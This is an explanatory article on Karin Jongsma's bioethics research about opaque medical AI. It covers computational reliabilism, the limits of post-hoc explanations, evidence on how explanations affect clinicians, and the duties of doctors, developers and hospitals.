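# Karin Jongsma on explainability, trust and responsibility in clinical AI

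## Black-box medical AI and the argument Jongsma starts from

Karin Rolanda Jongsma is a Dutch bioethicist at the university hospital UMC Utrecht. Since 2021 she has written, nearly always with co-authors, about whether doctors may rely on artificial intelligence they cannot explain, who must do what to make its use responsible, and what should happen when a doctor and an AI system disagree.

Such disagreements already occur in breast-cancer screening. Between July 2021 and February 2023, radiologists at twelve German screening sites could use a program called Vara MG when reading mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). The radiologist looked at the images first. If she judged them normal but the program had rated them highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspect region marked, and she had to decide whether to change her reading. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for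 cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) counted 2,233 examinations with such an alert among 260,739 women. Radiologists accepted the alert in 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer. Among the 260,739 women, doctors also found 20 cancers in examinations that the program had tagged as normal.

The marked region shows the radiologist where to look, but not why the program rates that tissue as suspicious, and with many such systems nobody could explain why. They learn patterns from thousands of labelled images instead of following rules written by a programmer. An AI system is opaque, or a black box, when people cannot follow or check how it gets from input to output. Explainability is the degree to which people can get understandable reasons for an output. Engineers often try to supply those reasons afterwards with a separate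 method, which produces a post-hoc explanation. One such method, LIME, fits a simple model around a single prediction. If a system predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

People can measure how often a system is right without being able to explain how it works. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports both for a Google system run on 115,973 British mammograms, with 39 months of follow-up. The system caught more cancers than the first human reader (54.1% sensitivity against 43.7%) but raised slightly more false alarms (94.3% specificity against 95.2%). Reliability is broader than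 either measure. A reliable system, in the sense used below, tends to give correct results over the range of cases for which people use it.

One reason to want explanations from medical AI is trust. *Ethics of AI in Radiology*, a 2022 review, found some consensus in the literature that black boxes can make clinicians and patients lose trust in AI systems, the idea being that people trust what they can understand. The other reason is accountability. Patients and colleagues expect a doctor who gets a diagnosis wrong to explain how she reached it. If it came from an opaque system, she cannot, and some ethicists conclude that nobody can then fairly hold her responsible. Jongsma and Juan Manuel Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, took on both worries in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2021. Jongsma's later work on AI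 starts from this paper.

### Jongsma's research

Jongsma trained in health sciences and took her doctorate in Rotterdam in 2016 with a thesis on advance directives in dementia research. She has been Professor of Ethics of Medical Biotechnology in Utrecht since 15 February 2026. In an interview for UMC Utrecht's *Karin Jongsma appointed as Professor*, she recalls that as a student, when a study showed that a medical intervention worked, she kept wondering whether it was also good, better than the alternatives, and something people should want. The 2021 paper centres on much the same gap between knowing that an intervention works and knowing whether it is good.

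Jongsma's question for a 2020 fellowship was how physicians can make good decisions when they use opaque medical AI, according to the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study's page *Jongsma, Karin*. She proposed to answer it by studying cases from clinical practice. RAIDIO (Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making) takes the same approach to radiology and pathology, the two specialties that work mainly from images. Maastricht University's *NWO research grant for Sally Wyatt* lists Wyatt, Annelien Bredenoord, Jongsma and Megan Milota as applicants. They planned to observe how professionals and patients engage with AI in the clinic, trace how doctors used images in the past, and make an ethnographic film for patients and the public.

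In 2023 the Dutch Research Council (NWO) awarded Jongsma a Vidi, a personal grant of up to €800,000 for five years of research, to study collaboration between doctors and AI. Medical writers use the word "collaboration" freely, and Jongsma is asking what it means when one of the parties is an AI. When UMC Utrecht announced the grant, it suggested that the relationship might resemble that between a boss and an employee, a police officer and a police dog, or two equals.

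She also leads the Value Alignment in Medical AI lab (VAMAI). NWO's €2.3 million award for the lab was announced around the start of 2026. According to EWUU, the alliance of Dutch institutions that paid for the preparatory work, the lab will examine whose values are considered in medical AI and why. One work package is about trust. While drafting the proposal, Jongsma told EWUU (2023) that she wanted to know how trust in AI arises and whether it is justified. The 2021 paper deals with the second question.

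### Why transparency does not remove opacity

Durán and Jongsma first ask whether a doctor has reason to believe an AI's output, because whether she may act on it depends on the answer. She is not morally justified in giving a treatment without reliable knowledge that it will probably help. If opacity removed every reason to believe the output, the ethical discussion would end there. They think many writers on the ethics of AI have assumed, without arguing for it, that it does.

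Durán and Jongsma take their notion of opacity from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know everything about it that bears on whether its result is justified. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, a paper about computer simulations, distinguished two ways this can happen. She may lack access to the steps, because the machine generates and discards them too fast. Or she may have access to them but be unable to survey them, meaning to check them all in a finite time. Opacity is therefore relative to the person. Someone who knows a processor's circuits can justify every step of a program that prints "hello world". No human could do the same for most scientific computing, and Humphreys calls such processes essentially opaque. Durán and Jongsma illustrate this by imagining that someone halts a running algorithm. Nobody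 could reconstruct its earlier state, explain its present one or predict the next.

Some opacity results from good engineering. A program that shows blood results has to store the haemoglobin value in some format, but the person who designs the screen can do so without knowing which. Durán and Jongsma call this methodological opacity. They set aside two other kinds, corporate secrecy and users' lack of technical training, because neither comes from the algorithm itself.

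Durán and Jongsma's most distinctive argument is against transparency as a remedy for opacity. If an algorithm, A, sorts images of skin lesions into melanomas, harmless moles and so on, engineers can try to explain it by building a second program, P. This program relates the size, shape and colour of a lesion to A's labels and presents the result as a heat map or a decision tree. The result may look persuasive, but the doctor needs a reason to believe that it represents A accurately. P may group cases in a biased way, or leave out variables on which A depends. To rule that out, she would need a further program to explain P, and the same question would arise about that program. Durán and Jongsma conclude that transparency moves the opacity from A to P, which is then treated as unproblematic. They think the same is true of audits of an algorithm's code or its functions.

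They respond only briefly to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's recommendation that medicine use models simple enough to read directly instead of black boxes. They ask whether a restriction to such models would defeat the purpose of using AI.

### How computational reliabilism justifies belief

If nothing inside an algorithm can give us reasons to believe its output, those reasons have to come from elsewhere. Durán and Jongsma adopt computational reliabilism, a theory Durán had developed with Nico Formanek. It holds that belief in a system's output is justified if the system reliably gives correct results, even if nobody can explain how it does so. The theory is based on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which makes the same claim about beliefs in general. Goldman illustrates the idea with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely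 that the next cup will be good, but a lucky good cup from an unreliable machine does not.

Durán and Formanek carry this over to computers. If a person S believes a proposition p because of a computational process m, and m is reliable, then S's belief is justified. The espresso comparison becomes an inequality:

P(next result is trustworthy | the process is reliable) > P(next result is trustworthy | the process is unreliable and was right by luck)

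Durán and Jongsma apply it to an invented system, dose-AI, which calculates chemotherapy doses for different cancers. In their example, staff who cannot follow the calculation are still justified in believing that a given dose is right, because it comes from a process that is right most of the time. The papers give no figure for how often the process must be right.

The argument therefore depends on the claim that dose-AI is reliable, and someone has to support that claim. Goldman's theory does not require anyone to do so, because whether a process is reliable does not depend on what people know about it. Durán and Formanek find this too lax for science. In their version, the user may rely on the method without first proving it sound, but a researcher who calls a test procedure reliable must give reasons. This produces a chain of processes, each used to support the reliability of the next,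 and they acknowledge that they cannot tell where it ends.

The reasons come from reliability indicators, which are evidence from outside the algorithm that it works. Durán and Jongsma adopt four indicators from the earlier paper.

The first is verification and validation. Verification compares a program's answers with known solutions to show that it computes what it should. Validation compares them with real-world data. For example, one might compare an algorithm's forecast of a disease with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of it.

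Robustness analysis, the second, means checking whether different models produce the same result. Durán and Formanek give the example of two very differently built simulations of an epidemic in Italy. The simulations produced similar dates for the epidemic's peak, which suggests that the timing was not an artefact of either model. Their estimates of how many people would fall ill differed by 5 to 10%, which the researchers traced to one model's cruder assumptions about who meets whom.

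The third indicator is a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. Techniques that work tend to stay in use, and programmers learn from failures what to avoid. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, cites the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose badly tested software gave patients overdoses.

Expert knowledge comes last. It is the judgement of the people who choose a system's assumptions and decide which results are plausible. Durán and Formanek had considered it rather weak on its own, since experts can be idiosyncratic, and ranked verification and validation well above it. But Durán and Jongsma give it most of their attention, because medicine depends heavily on experts and a system's reliability varies from one hospital to the next. Their example is Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan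 Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Durán later added that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local clinicians' best judgement, and he calls such systems only locally reliable. Google's mammography system is a milder case. When researchers tried it at twelve sites, the new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset its threshold for flagging a scan.

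Durán and Jongsma then add transparency as a fifth indicator, despite having just argued against it. They call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable, which is hard to reconcile with their abstract's claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency. Critics soon disputed several steps of the argument. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) returned to the abstract's position that nobody has to examine the algorithm's inner workings. They also stressed that the list of indicators is neither complete nor ranked, so it could, for instance, include a measure of each output's uncertainty, and that trust comes in degrees, depending on which indicators a system satisfies and how well.

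Durán has since sorted the indicators into three types: technical performance, the soundness of the science built into the system, and the testing and debate through which communities accept or reject it. The second type guards against mistaking accuracy for reliability. Durán discusses a neural network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained to classify people in identity photographs as criminals or non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect. Durán denies that this score justifies believing that a given person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, which the network did not take into account.

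### Why a justified belief does not yet justify acting on it

The argument so far supports using black boxes. In its last step, Durán and Jongsma limit what doctors may do with them, holding that justified belief in an output is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it.

They imagine an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection. It predicts a raised risk, and everyone on the ward has good reason to believe it. Some doctors give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others, also to be safe, wait for the first symptoms, because the side effects of antibiotics are justified only if the baby is really going to fall ill. The first group will treat some babies who would have stayed healthy, and the second risks letting a preventable infection develop. Doctors can use the prediction to justify either choice, so it cannot settle which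 is right, and neither could an explanation of how the algorithm reached it.

In this example the doctors share a principle but apply it differently. Doctors or their patients often disagree about the values themselves, and in some areas of medicine experts dispute what risk is acceptable or whether a certain illness exists. Durán and Jongsma see no convincing way for an algorithm to make these trade-offs by itself. They therefore want people to deliberate over its output, however reliable it is, and they reject the idea that AI should replace physicians.

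Durán and Jongsma apply the same reasoning to patient autonomy. Some ethicists fear that an AI that ranks treatments by how far they prolong life will override patients who care more about avoiding suffering. Durán and Jongsma agree that this would be wrong, but they attribute the problem to the lack of choice, which could also occur with a fully transparent system. They propose that the system offer several suitable treatments, and that either the system or the physician provide the risks and side effects of each.

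They deny that opacity frees doctors from accountability. Physicians already answer for their use of MRI scanners, whose inner workings they do not fully understand, because they understand and control them well enough. People also accept the reasons a colleague gives after making a decision, without needing to see into her brain. A doctor can be accountable for using an opaque system on the same terms, provided she has the skills to work with it, a condition that Jongsma's later papers spell out. She must be able to explain to her patient what each treatment would mean for him, but she does not have to explain the algorithm that ranked the treatments.

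## Whether doctors need explanations to trust medical AI

Durán and Jongsma concluded in 2021 that a doctor can be justified in believing a reliable system's output without an explanation of it. An explanation might still help, for instance by showing the doctor when the system has gone wrong. Jongsma's position has softened a little in her later writing on explanation.

In 2022 Durán, the Delft ethicist Martin Sand and Jongsma introduced a journal issue on the subject with *The ethics and epistemology of explanatory AI in medicine and healthcare*. They wrote that whether explainability is philosophically and computationally possible at all is disputed. According to a summary by ASAHP, an American association of health-profession schools, they observed that computer scientists, philosophers and natural scientists give different answers.

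Jongsma returned to explanation for another reason in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026). A doctor who disagrees with an AI should reconsider her judgment, but an opaque system gives her little information to help her do so. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma therefore look for ways to give her more. They call post-hoc explanations "sometimes helpful" but no panacea, and point to reliability indicators as an alternative. They also concede that opacity may still hinder critical scrutiny, and that the more kinds of evidence a system can process, the harder it becomes to see which of them influenced its output.

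Between 2021 and 2026, the question shifted from whether an explanation can justify a belief to whether it helps a doctor deliberate, which is an easier standard to meet. For example, a heat map that only roughly matches how a system works may still make a radiologist look again at tissue she had passed over.

### The evidence behind the doubts

Pozzi and colleagues support their doubts about explanations with two papers from 2021, neither of which is an experiment on doctors.

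In their policy paper *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) distinguish interpretable AI, whose models are simple enough to read, from black boxes with post-hoc explanations. They argue that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the black box perfectly, because a perfect match would be no different from the black box itself. Doctors who accept such an explanation therefore gain only what the paper calls "ersatz understanding". This is close to Durán and Jongsma's argument against transparency. Babic and colleagues also warn that changing a few pixels in an image can produce a very different explanation, and that a simple explanation can make a doctor overconfident and mislead investigators after a mistake.

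Babic and colleagues want regulators to examine how a device performs when its intended users operate it, and to require clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices. Many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe, but they know the regulator approved it and other experts use it. Babic and colleagues think doctors could trust AI on similar grounds.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements and listed the carbohydrate saving and flavour match of each. Some participants saw this advice at once. Others saw it only after making their own choice, waiting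 30 seconds or clicking a button. The researchers call these requirements cognitive forcing functions because they are meant to make people think before accepting advice.

When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its advice at once found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% with cognitive forcing and 49% with no AI. Over all questions, though, both groups with AI did better than the group without it (56% and 57%, against 42%). Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that did most to stop them following bad advice.

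This experiment shows that people often follow an AI's wrong advice despite an explanation, and that making them think first helps somewhat. Pozzi and colleagues cite it as a sign that explanations can backfire by giving people a false sense of justification, but it cannot show that because every version of the AI came with explanations.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from May 2026, covers 34 studies that measured how explainable AI affected clinicians' decisions. Diagnostic performance improved in 23 of them and did not change significantly in four. But most of the 34 used before-and-after comparisons or similar measures. In one, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when clinicians had AI assistance that included explanations. This kind of comparison cannot separate the effect of the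 explanations from that of the AI's advice.

A better test gives everyone the advice but only some people the explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports such an experiment. When the AI was right, explanations raised the share of decisions that followed its advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. But their effect was not measurably different when the AI was wrong. If the advice is usually right, people who follow it more often will do better on average, even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes.

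Clinicians seem susceptible to this too. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier work that nearly all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

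The effect also depends on the user and the kind of explanation. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises research by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. It also describes an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the image in front of them than with ones that used typical examples.

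AI can also give doctors reasons in the form of sources they can check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an assistant that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing the assistant's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether each source supported the assistant's answer. When physicians were right at first and the assistant was wrong, they nearly always kept their own answer if they saw no support in the sources (23 of 25 cases), but usually gave it up if they thought a source supported the assistant (15 of 23).

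These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so harder questions may account for part of the difference. It was also reasonable for the physicians to pay attention to the sources, because the assistant was right on 92.9% of questions when at least one citation supported its answer and on 65.8% when none did. A citation is evidence from outside the algorithm, the kind that Durán and Jongsma prefer, and does not show how the assistant arrived at an answer, but it too can make a doctor abandon a correct judgement.

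"Sometimes helpful" is therefore a fair description of explanations. The experiments give little reason to expect them to alert doctors to errors, which is what doctors would most want them to do.

### Objections to relying on reliability

If explanations do so little, reliability has to carry more of the weight, and several authors doubt that it can.

The philosopher Alex John London has argued that accuracy matters more than explainability, because doctors have long used treatments such as aspirin and lithium without fully knowing why they work. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues reply in *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) that accuracy is not enough when medicine allocates scarce resources, such as livers for transplant. They grant that accurate predictions help doctors do the most good with the available livers, but they argue that the procedure must also be fair. People must be able to see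 how it works, check it for bias and hold someone accountable for it, and Rueda and colleagues think an unexplainable algorithm threatens all of this.

A defender of reliability could answer that patients are entitled to know the allocation rule, but not how every instrument works. A hospital can publish and defend a rule that livers go first to the patients most likely to die without one, even if an opaque system estimates that risk. This answer holds only if the estimates are fair. If the system underestimates the risk for some group, patients in that group are less likely to get a liver than they should be, even though the rule looks impartial. Researchers can detect this bias by comparing predictions with outcomes, but only for the groups they think to check.

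The objection is therefore still largely convincing, and even Babic and colleagues accept a version of it. If an AI system helps decide which patients get scarce dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model from the start, even if it were less accurate. This is a reason to doubt Durán and Jongsma's quick dismissal of simpler models, but it doesn't support post-hoc explanations, because the decision would still rely on a black box.

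Patients also need to be able to contest a diagnosis, as the ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have insisted. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, they argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. They also point out that a "locked" model, one that has stopped learning, always gives the same output for the same input. A patient who doubts her result will therefore learn nothing new if the hospital runs the same scan through the system again.

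Much of what the patient needs, however, lies outside the algorithm. She can ask whether the system had the right scan and an up-to-date history, how often it makes mistakes with patients like her, and whether a doctor checked the result. Pozzi and colleagues also hold that doctors must be answerable to patients, which requires them to reconstruct the reasons for a course of treatment. A doctor can do this if the AI's output was one piece of evidence among several. If it was the only evidence, the doctor can only cite the system's track record. Pozzi and colleagues mention programs that detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, as one of the exceptional cases where the output can stand alone. In those cases, an independent examination would serve the patient better than a heat map.

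A third group of critics thinks trust involves more than reliability. Herzog, Blank and Stahl (2024), in *Towards trustworthy medical AI ecosystems*, distinguish expecting someone to perform well from trusting them to take your goals as their own. A woman facing a dangerous birth may want the doctors to save her child before herself. She needs doctors who know this and will act on it, which may matter much more to her than their technical reliability. Machines have no motives, so an AI system can be trustworthy only in a derived sense, through the people who make, regulate and use it. After a workshop with 14 experts, Goisauf, Cano Abadía and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*, likewise concluded that trust centres on people rather than tools.

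Herzog and colleagues mention one possible reply, by Ferrario and co-authors, that trust in technology is just reliance. Durán and Jongsma do not need such a strong claim. They asked when a doctor has reason to believe an output, and goodwill is not enough, since a well-meaning manufacturer can sell an inaccurate system. An explanation of the algorithm would not reveal anyone's goodwill either. The objection is therefore a good reason to examine manufacturers and hospitals closely, but not to demand explanations.

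### Too much trust and too little

Doctors may trust a system more or less than its reliability warrants. *Why we should not mistake accuracy of medical AI for efficiency* (Jongsma, Sand and Milota, 2024) describes the consequences of both errors. A doctor who trusts too much may copy wrong or biased advice. This saves time at first, but the mistakes harm patients and eventually take up time as well. A doctor who trusts too little may order unnecessary tests, and one with no trust will not use the system.

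Jongsma and colleagues also distinguish between having good grounds to trust a system and actually trusting it. Ethicists can work out when a doctor should trust a system, but the doctor will not necessarily trust it. The hope that AI will save time may also lead people to trust it without good grounds. Jongsma and colleagues call for more research on both points.

They note that medical AI is prone to false positives and warn that doctors who trust it too little and question it too much will order needless tests. But whether a further test is needless depends partly on how common the disease is. The following example is not theirs, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 people have a disease, and that a system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

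| | System flags | System clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Do not have it | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 (about 8%) of the 1,080 people the system flags are ill. A doctor who orders another test after a positive result is trusting the system about as much as she should. She can be far more confident in a negative result, which is wrong about once in 900 cases. The German mammography alerts had a similar yield, as about 9% of them led to the discovery of a cancer.

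The example also shows a weakness in the idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right. This system is right in 9,000 of 10,000 cases, yet most of its positive results are false. A program that cleared everyone would be right 99% of the time but would find no disease. Computational reliabilists can avoid this problem by assessing how reliable each kind of output is among the patients concerned, which Durán and Jongsma's open list of indicators allows. Doctors would still need to know how common the disease is, and an explanation of the algorithm would not provide that.

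In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a 2026 interview study, physicians wanted to judge AI by its error rates, false positives and scientific validation. They also worried about false certainty, and one radiologist complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know."

### Claims that AI outperforms doctors

Trust also depends on what doctors read about AI, including reports that it outperforms them. *Ethical guidance for reporting and evaluating claims of AI outperforming human doctors* (2024), by Drogt, Milota, van den Brink and Jongsma, is meant for people who write, edit and peer review such reports, and supplements existing reporting guidelines for machine learning in healthcare. Jongsma and her co-authors write that these claims often lack specificity, context and empirical grounding, and that much of the evidence is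 unconvincing or not transparently reported.

The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues illustrates what these demands mean in practice. It was designed to examine how physicians use an AI assistant, but its data also allow a comparison between them. Physicians were right in 70.8% of decisions on their own and 82.6% with the assistant's help. The assistant's own answers were right in about 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so a newspaper could report that AI had beaten dermatologists.

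The AI beat the physicians at written questions with one correct answer each, and the physicians had no patient to examine or question. The questions came from existing collections, which a model may have seen in training. Chanda and colleagues also tested models on open-ended questions about cases published after the models' training had ended. Without access to sources, GPT-5 scored 92.7% on the older questions and 77.1% on the new ones, though the different formats make the two scores hard to compare.

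Even with those qualifications, the result is impressive, particularly because the assistant in the physician study ran on Llama 4 Scout. Without sources, Llama 4 scored only 51.3% on the newer questions, far below GPT-5. Pozzi and colleagues, citing the 2024 guidance, write that claims about AI's accuracy or superiority are often "largely over-inflated". By 2026 that judgment was also too general, since it may be true of treatment decisions but false of written dermatology questions.

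The same standards apply to claims that AI falls short. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, cite a test in which five general-purpose models interpreted a single head scan. One model mistook a stroke caused by a blocked artery for a bleed, an error that could lead to disastrous treatment. Toma and Yusupov conclude that such models are too inconsistent to work autonomously in the clinic, but one scan is far too little evidence for a general conclusion either way.

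Trials in real care give better evidence, but they often test doctors using AI rather than AI alone. A large Swedish trial, for example, compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with standard reading by two radiologists. A good result in such a trial is a reason to give radiologists the system, but it does not show that the system would do better without them.

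## What doctors, developers and hospitals must do

A trial of doctors using AI also tests how well they use it. An accurate system can still lead to harm if a doctor applies it to the wrong kind of scan or misunderstands its output. Sand, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Responsibility beyond design* that the ethical debate about medical AI has focused on what engineers should build into it, such as fairness, privacy and explainability, and neglected the people who use it.

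Jongsma and her co-authors distinguish two kinds of responsibility. Backward-looking responsibility covers accountability, liability and blame after harm has occurred. Forward-looking responsibility covers the duties and skills that prevent harm. If a radiologist misses a tumour because she relied on a program that cannot detect that type, a court may later ask whether she was at fault. Her forward-looking responsibility was to find out what the program could detect before she used it.

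Sand and colleagues see these duties as a safeguard for when a doctor can neither confirm nor refute an output. They suggest that a system's accuracy and its users' skill might together outweigh the remaining worries about opacity. They also describe the skills that Durán and Jongsma had made a condition of accountability.

### What radiology training leaves out

Hospitals already use entrustable professional activities (EPAs) to decide which tasks a trainee can handle. An EPA is a unit of medical work that a trainee may do unsupervised once her supervisors judge her competent, usually after seeing her do it well several times. She first watches, then does the work under direct supervision, then with a supervisor who comes when called, and then with one who checks from a distance or afterwards. At the fifth and last level, she supervises junior colleagues.

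Sand and colleagues examine a list of ten entrustable professional activities for radiologists, which includes interpreting examinations, obtaining consent, communicating results and identifying system failures. The failures it covers all arise in interactions between people, and no item explicitly concerns technical skill. The list does not require radiologists to understand how an MRI scanner produces an image, although many writers expect doctors to be able to explain AI. Sand and colleagues propose adding six competencies.

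These do not fit the format perfectly, because a supervisor cannot observe a trainee's awareness of a program's limits the way she can observe the trainee interpreting a scan. Training programmes would probably have to test most of the six as part of a larger activity, such as interpreting mammograms with AI.

### The six competencies

The first is a duty to tell patients about uncertainty. Suppose a program marks a spot as malignant but the radiologist sees nothing wrong there. If she still recommends a biopsy, she should tell the patient that she is relying on the program, how accurate it was in tests, and how well those results are likely to apply in her hospital. Sand and colleagues mention sensitivity and specificity, but a patient with a positive result most needs to know how often positive results are wrong. As the invented example above showed, most of them can be wrong even when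 sensitivity and specificity are both high.

Doctors must also judge whether an output is plausible. Sand and colleagues give the deliberately exaggerated example of a program that suggests prostate cancer from a brain scan. A doctor can reject this without any explanation of the algorithm, as long as she knows roughly what the program does and what data it uses. But this check will mainly catch gross malfunctions, because most dangerous errors look more sensible. A false alarm over a real shadow in a breast, for example, is plausible.

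A doctor has to know the input data and its quality to notice subtler problems. A program may fail on a blurred image if it was trained on sharp ones, or on a child if it was trained on adults. A radiologist can see that an image is blurred, but she will know whose scans the program was trained on only if the manufacturer tells her.

The fourth competency is guarding against the decline of one's own skills. Radiologists become more accurate with practice, and they will get less of it if AI regularly analyses images for them. They may also develop automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. Sand and colleagues want radiologists to keep practising even if the system is reliable, which could mean reading some scans without it. They disagree with the physicians Jha and Topol, who suggested in 2016 that radiologists would no longer need to learn to interpret scans.

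Doctors also need to know the limits of what a system can do. A program that detects prostate cancer typically cannot detect other cancers, so a negative result does not mean the patient is healthy. This advice suits the narrow systems of 2021 better than general-purpose models, which will answer questions about almost any image. With those, doctors need to know which uses the model has been tested for.

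The last competency is monitoring the program's performance over time and reporting changes. A software update can make a program worse, and hackers can alter it without leaving physical traces. A radiologist might notice, for instance, that the program has flagged far fewer scans since last month's update.

### What pathologists and radiologists expect

In the RAIDIO project, Jongsma and her colleagues interviewed people who would have to take on such duties. For *Integrating artificial intelligence in pathology*, Drogt, Milota and colleagues (2022) spoke by telephone to 15 pathologists, seven laboratory technicians and two computer scientists at the university hospitals in Utrecht and Nijmegen, whose pathology departments had largely replaced the microscope with digital images. Most interviewees expected pathologists to remain responsible for the diagnosis. One compared AI to an autopilot,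 and another to the machines in a chemistry laboratory, which the chemist is responsible for calibrating.

Many interviewees had little interest in how the algorithms work, provided they could validate the results. Some wanted to know more if AI were to make complex diagnoses, and one pathologist thought knowing how people had designed a system would help her colleagues trace its mistakes. These views are close to Durán and Jongsma's position, though the interviewees were mostly talking about systems they had not yet used.

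For *The Promise of AI for Image-Driven Medicine* (2024), Drogt, Milota and colleagues interviewed ten radiologists, seven pathologists and four computer scientists in Utrecht. Most of the doctors saw themselves as the "final check" on AI's work. They hoped it would take over tedious tasks, but some feared it would create new ones. As the number of scans grows, one radiologist said, "I'll also have to manage the AI." The radiologists already had a program that looks for blood clots in the lungs. It was very accurate and sped up diagnosis, but they still had to verify its findings, and some found its alerts disruptive.

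The 2024 paper also lists the AI systems in the two departments, the risk of each, and how easily a doctor can check its output. A pathologist can count dividing cells herself if she doubts the program's count, so the risk is low. She cannot easily check a prediction of whether an early colon cancer will spread, so the final check is weak there even though the risk is high.

Both sets of interviews took place in 2020 and 2021 in well-resourced departments, and the doctors least willing to consider AI did not take part in the second set. The interviews are good evidence of how doctors interested in AI saw their future role, but not of how well they would perform it.

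### What developers and hospitals owe

Sand and colleagues criticise Ploug and Holm for not making clear whether radiologists, nurses or administrators must give patients the information they need to contest a diagnosis. Their own paper has a similar gap, since it sets out six competencies for doctors but has no comparable list for developers or hospitals. They do warn against overburdening doctors and leave open whether other professionals or mixed teams should take on some of the tasks.

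In an interview with UMC Utrecht, Jongsma said that early decisions that seem purely technical determine who can use a technology and what they will need. If so, developers partly decide how much work doctors will have. Jongsma therefore wants ethicists to work alongside developers from the start, an approach she calls ethical parallel research. She told EWUU in another interview that she hopes to help developers and insurers design and guide AI so that people use it well.

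Hospitals get somewhat clearer instructions. In the 2022 study, Drogt and colleagues recommend that pathology departments train everyone who will work with AI and consider early on how it will change people's roles. They warn that the burden will otherwise fall on individual users. In their 2024 article on accuracy and efficiency, Jongsma and colleagues also expect IT experts and data scientists to keep systems up to date and monitor them, whereas in 2021 monitoring had been a task for doctors.

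That is a sensible change, because one doctor sees too few cases to notice a gradual decline. Suppose she works in a programme that screens 5,000 women a year with AI, of whom about 40 have cancer. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, the programme would miss 12 cancers a year instead of 8. Chance could easily produce that difference, and many of the missed cancers would be found only a year or two later, perhaps at another hospital. Among 100,000 women, the same fall would mean about 80 more missed cancers, far too many to attribute to chance. Only an organisation that pools results from many doctors can monitor for such a decline.

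Even so, Jongsma and her co-authors do not specify what a manufacturer must disclose or when a hospital must withdraw a system. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026), the legal scholar Amelie Berz argues that English law should require doctors to use or rely on an AI system only if an institution has validated it and they have enough information to judge its outputs. This would move part of the burden of justification from doctors to those who design, approve and endorse such systems. A court could draw conclusions against any of these parties that failed to keep or disclose information within its control. Berz gives explanations of individual outputs a larger role than Durán and Jongsma do, but her validation rule would suit their emphasis on reliability.

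### The objection that doctors carry too much

In the *BMJ* article *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that relying on doctors to oversee AI shifts responsibility for its safety from developers to doctors. They imagine an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the tool turns out to be right. American and European regulators and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this assumes doctors with little time to spare can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex systems.

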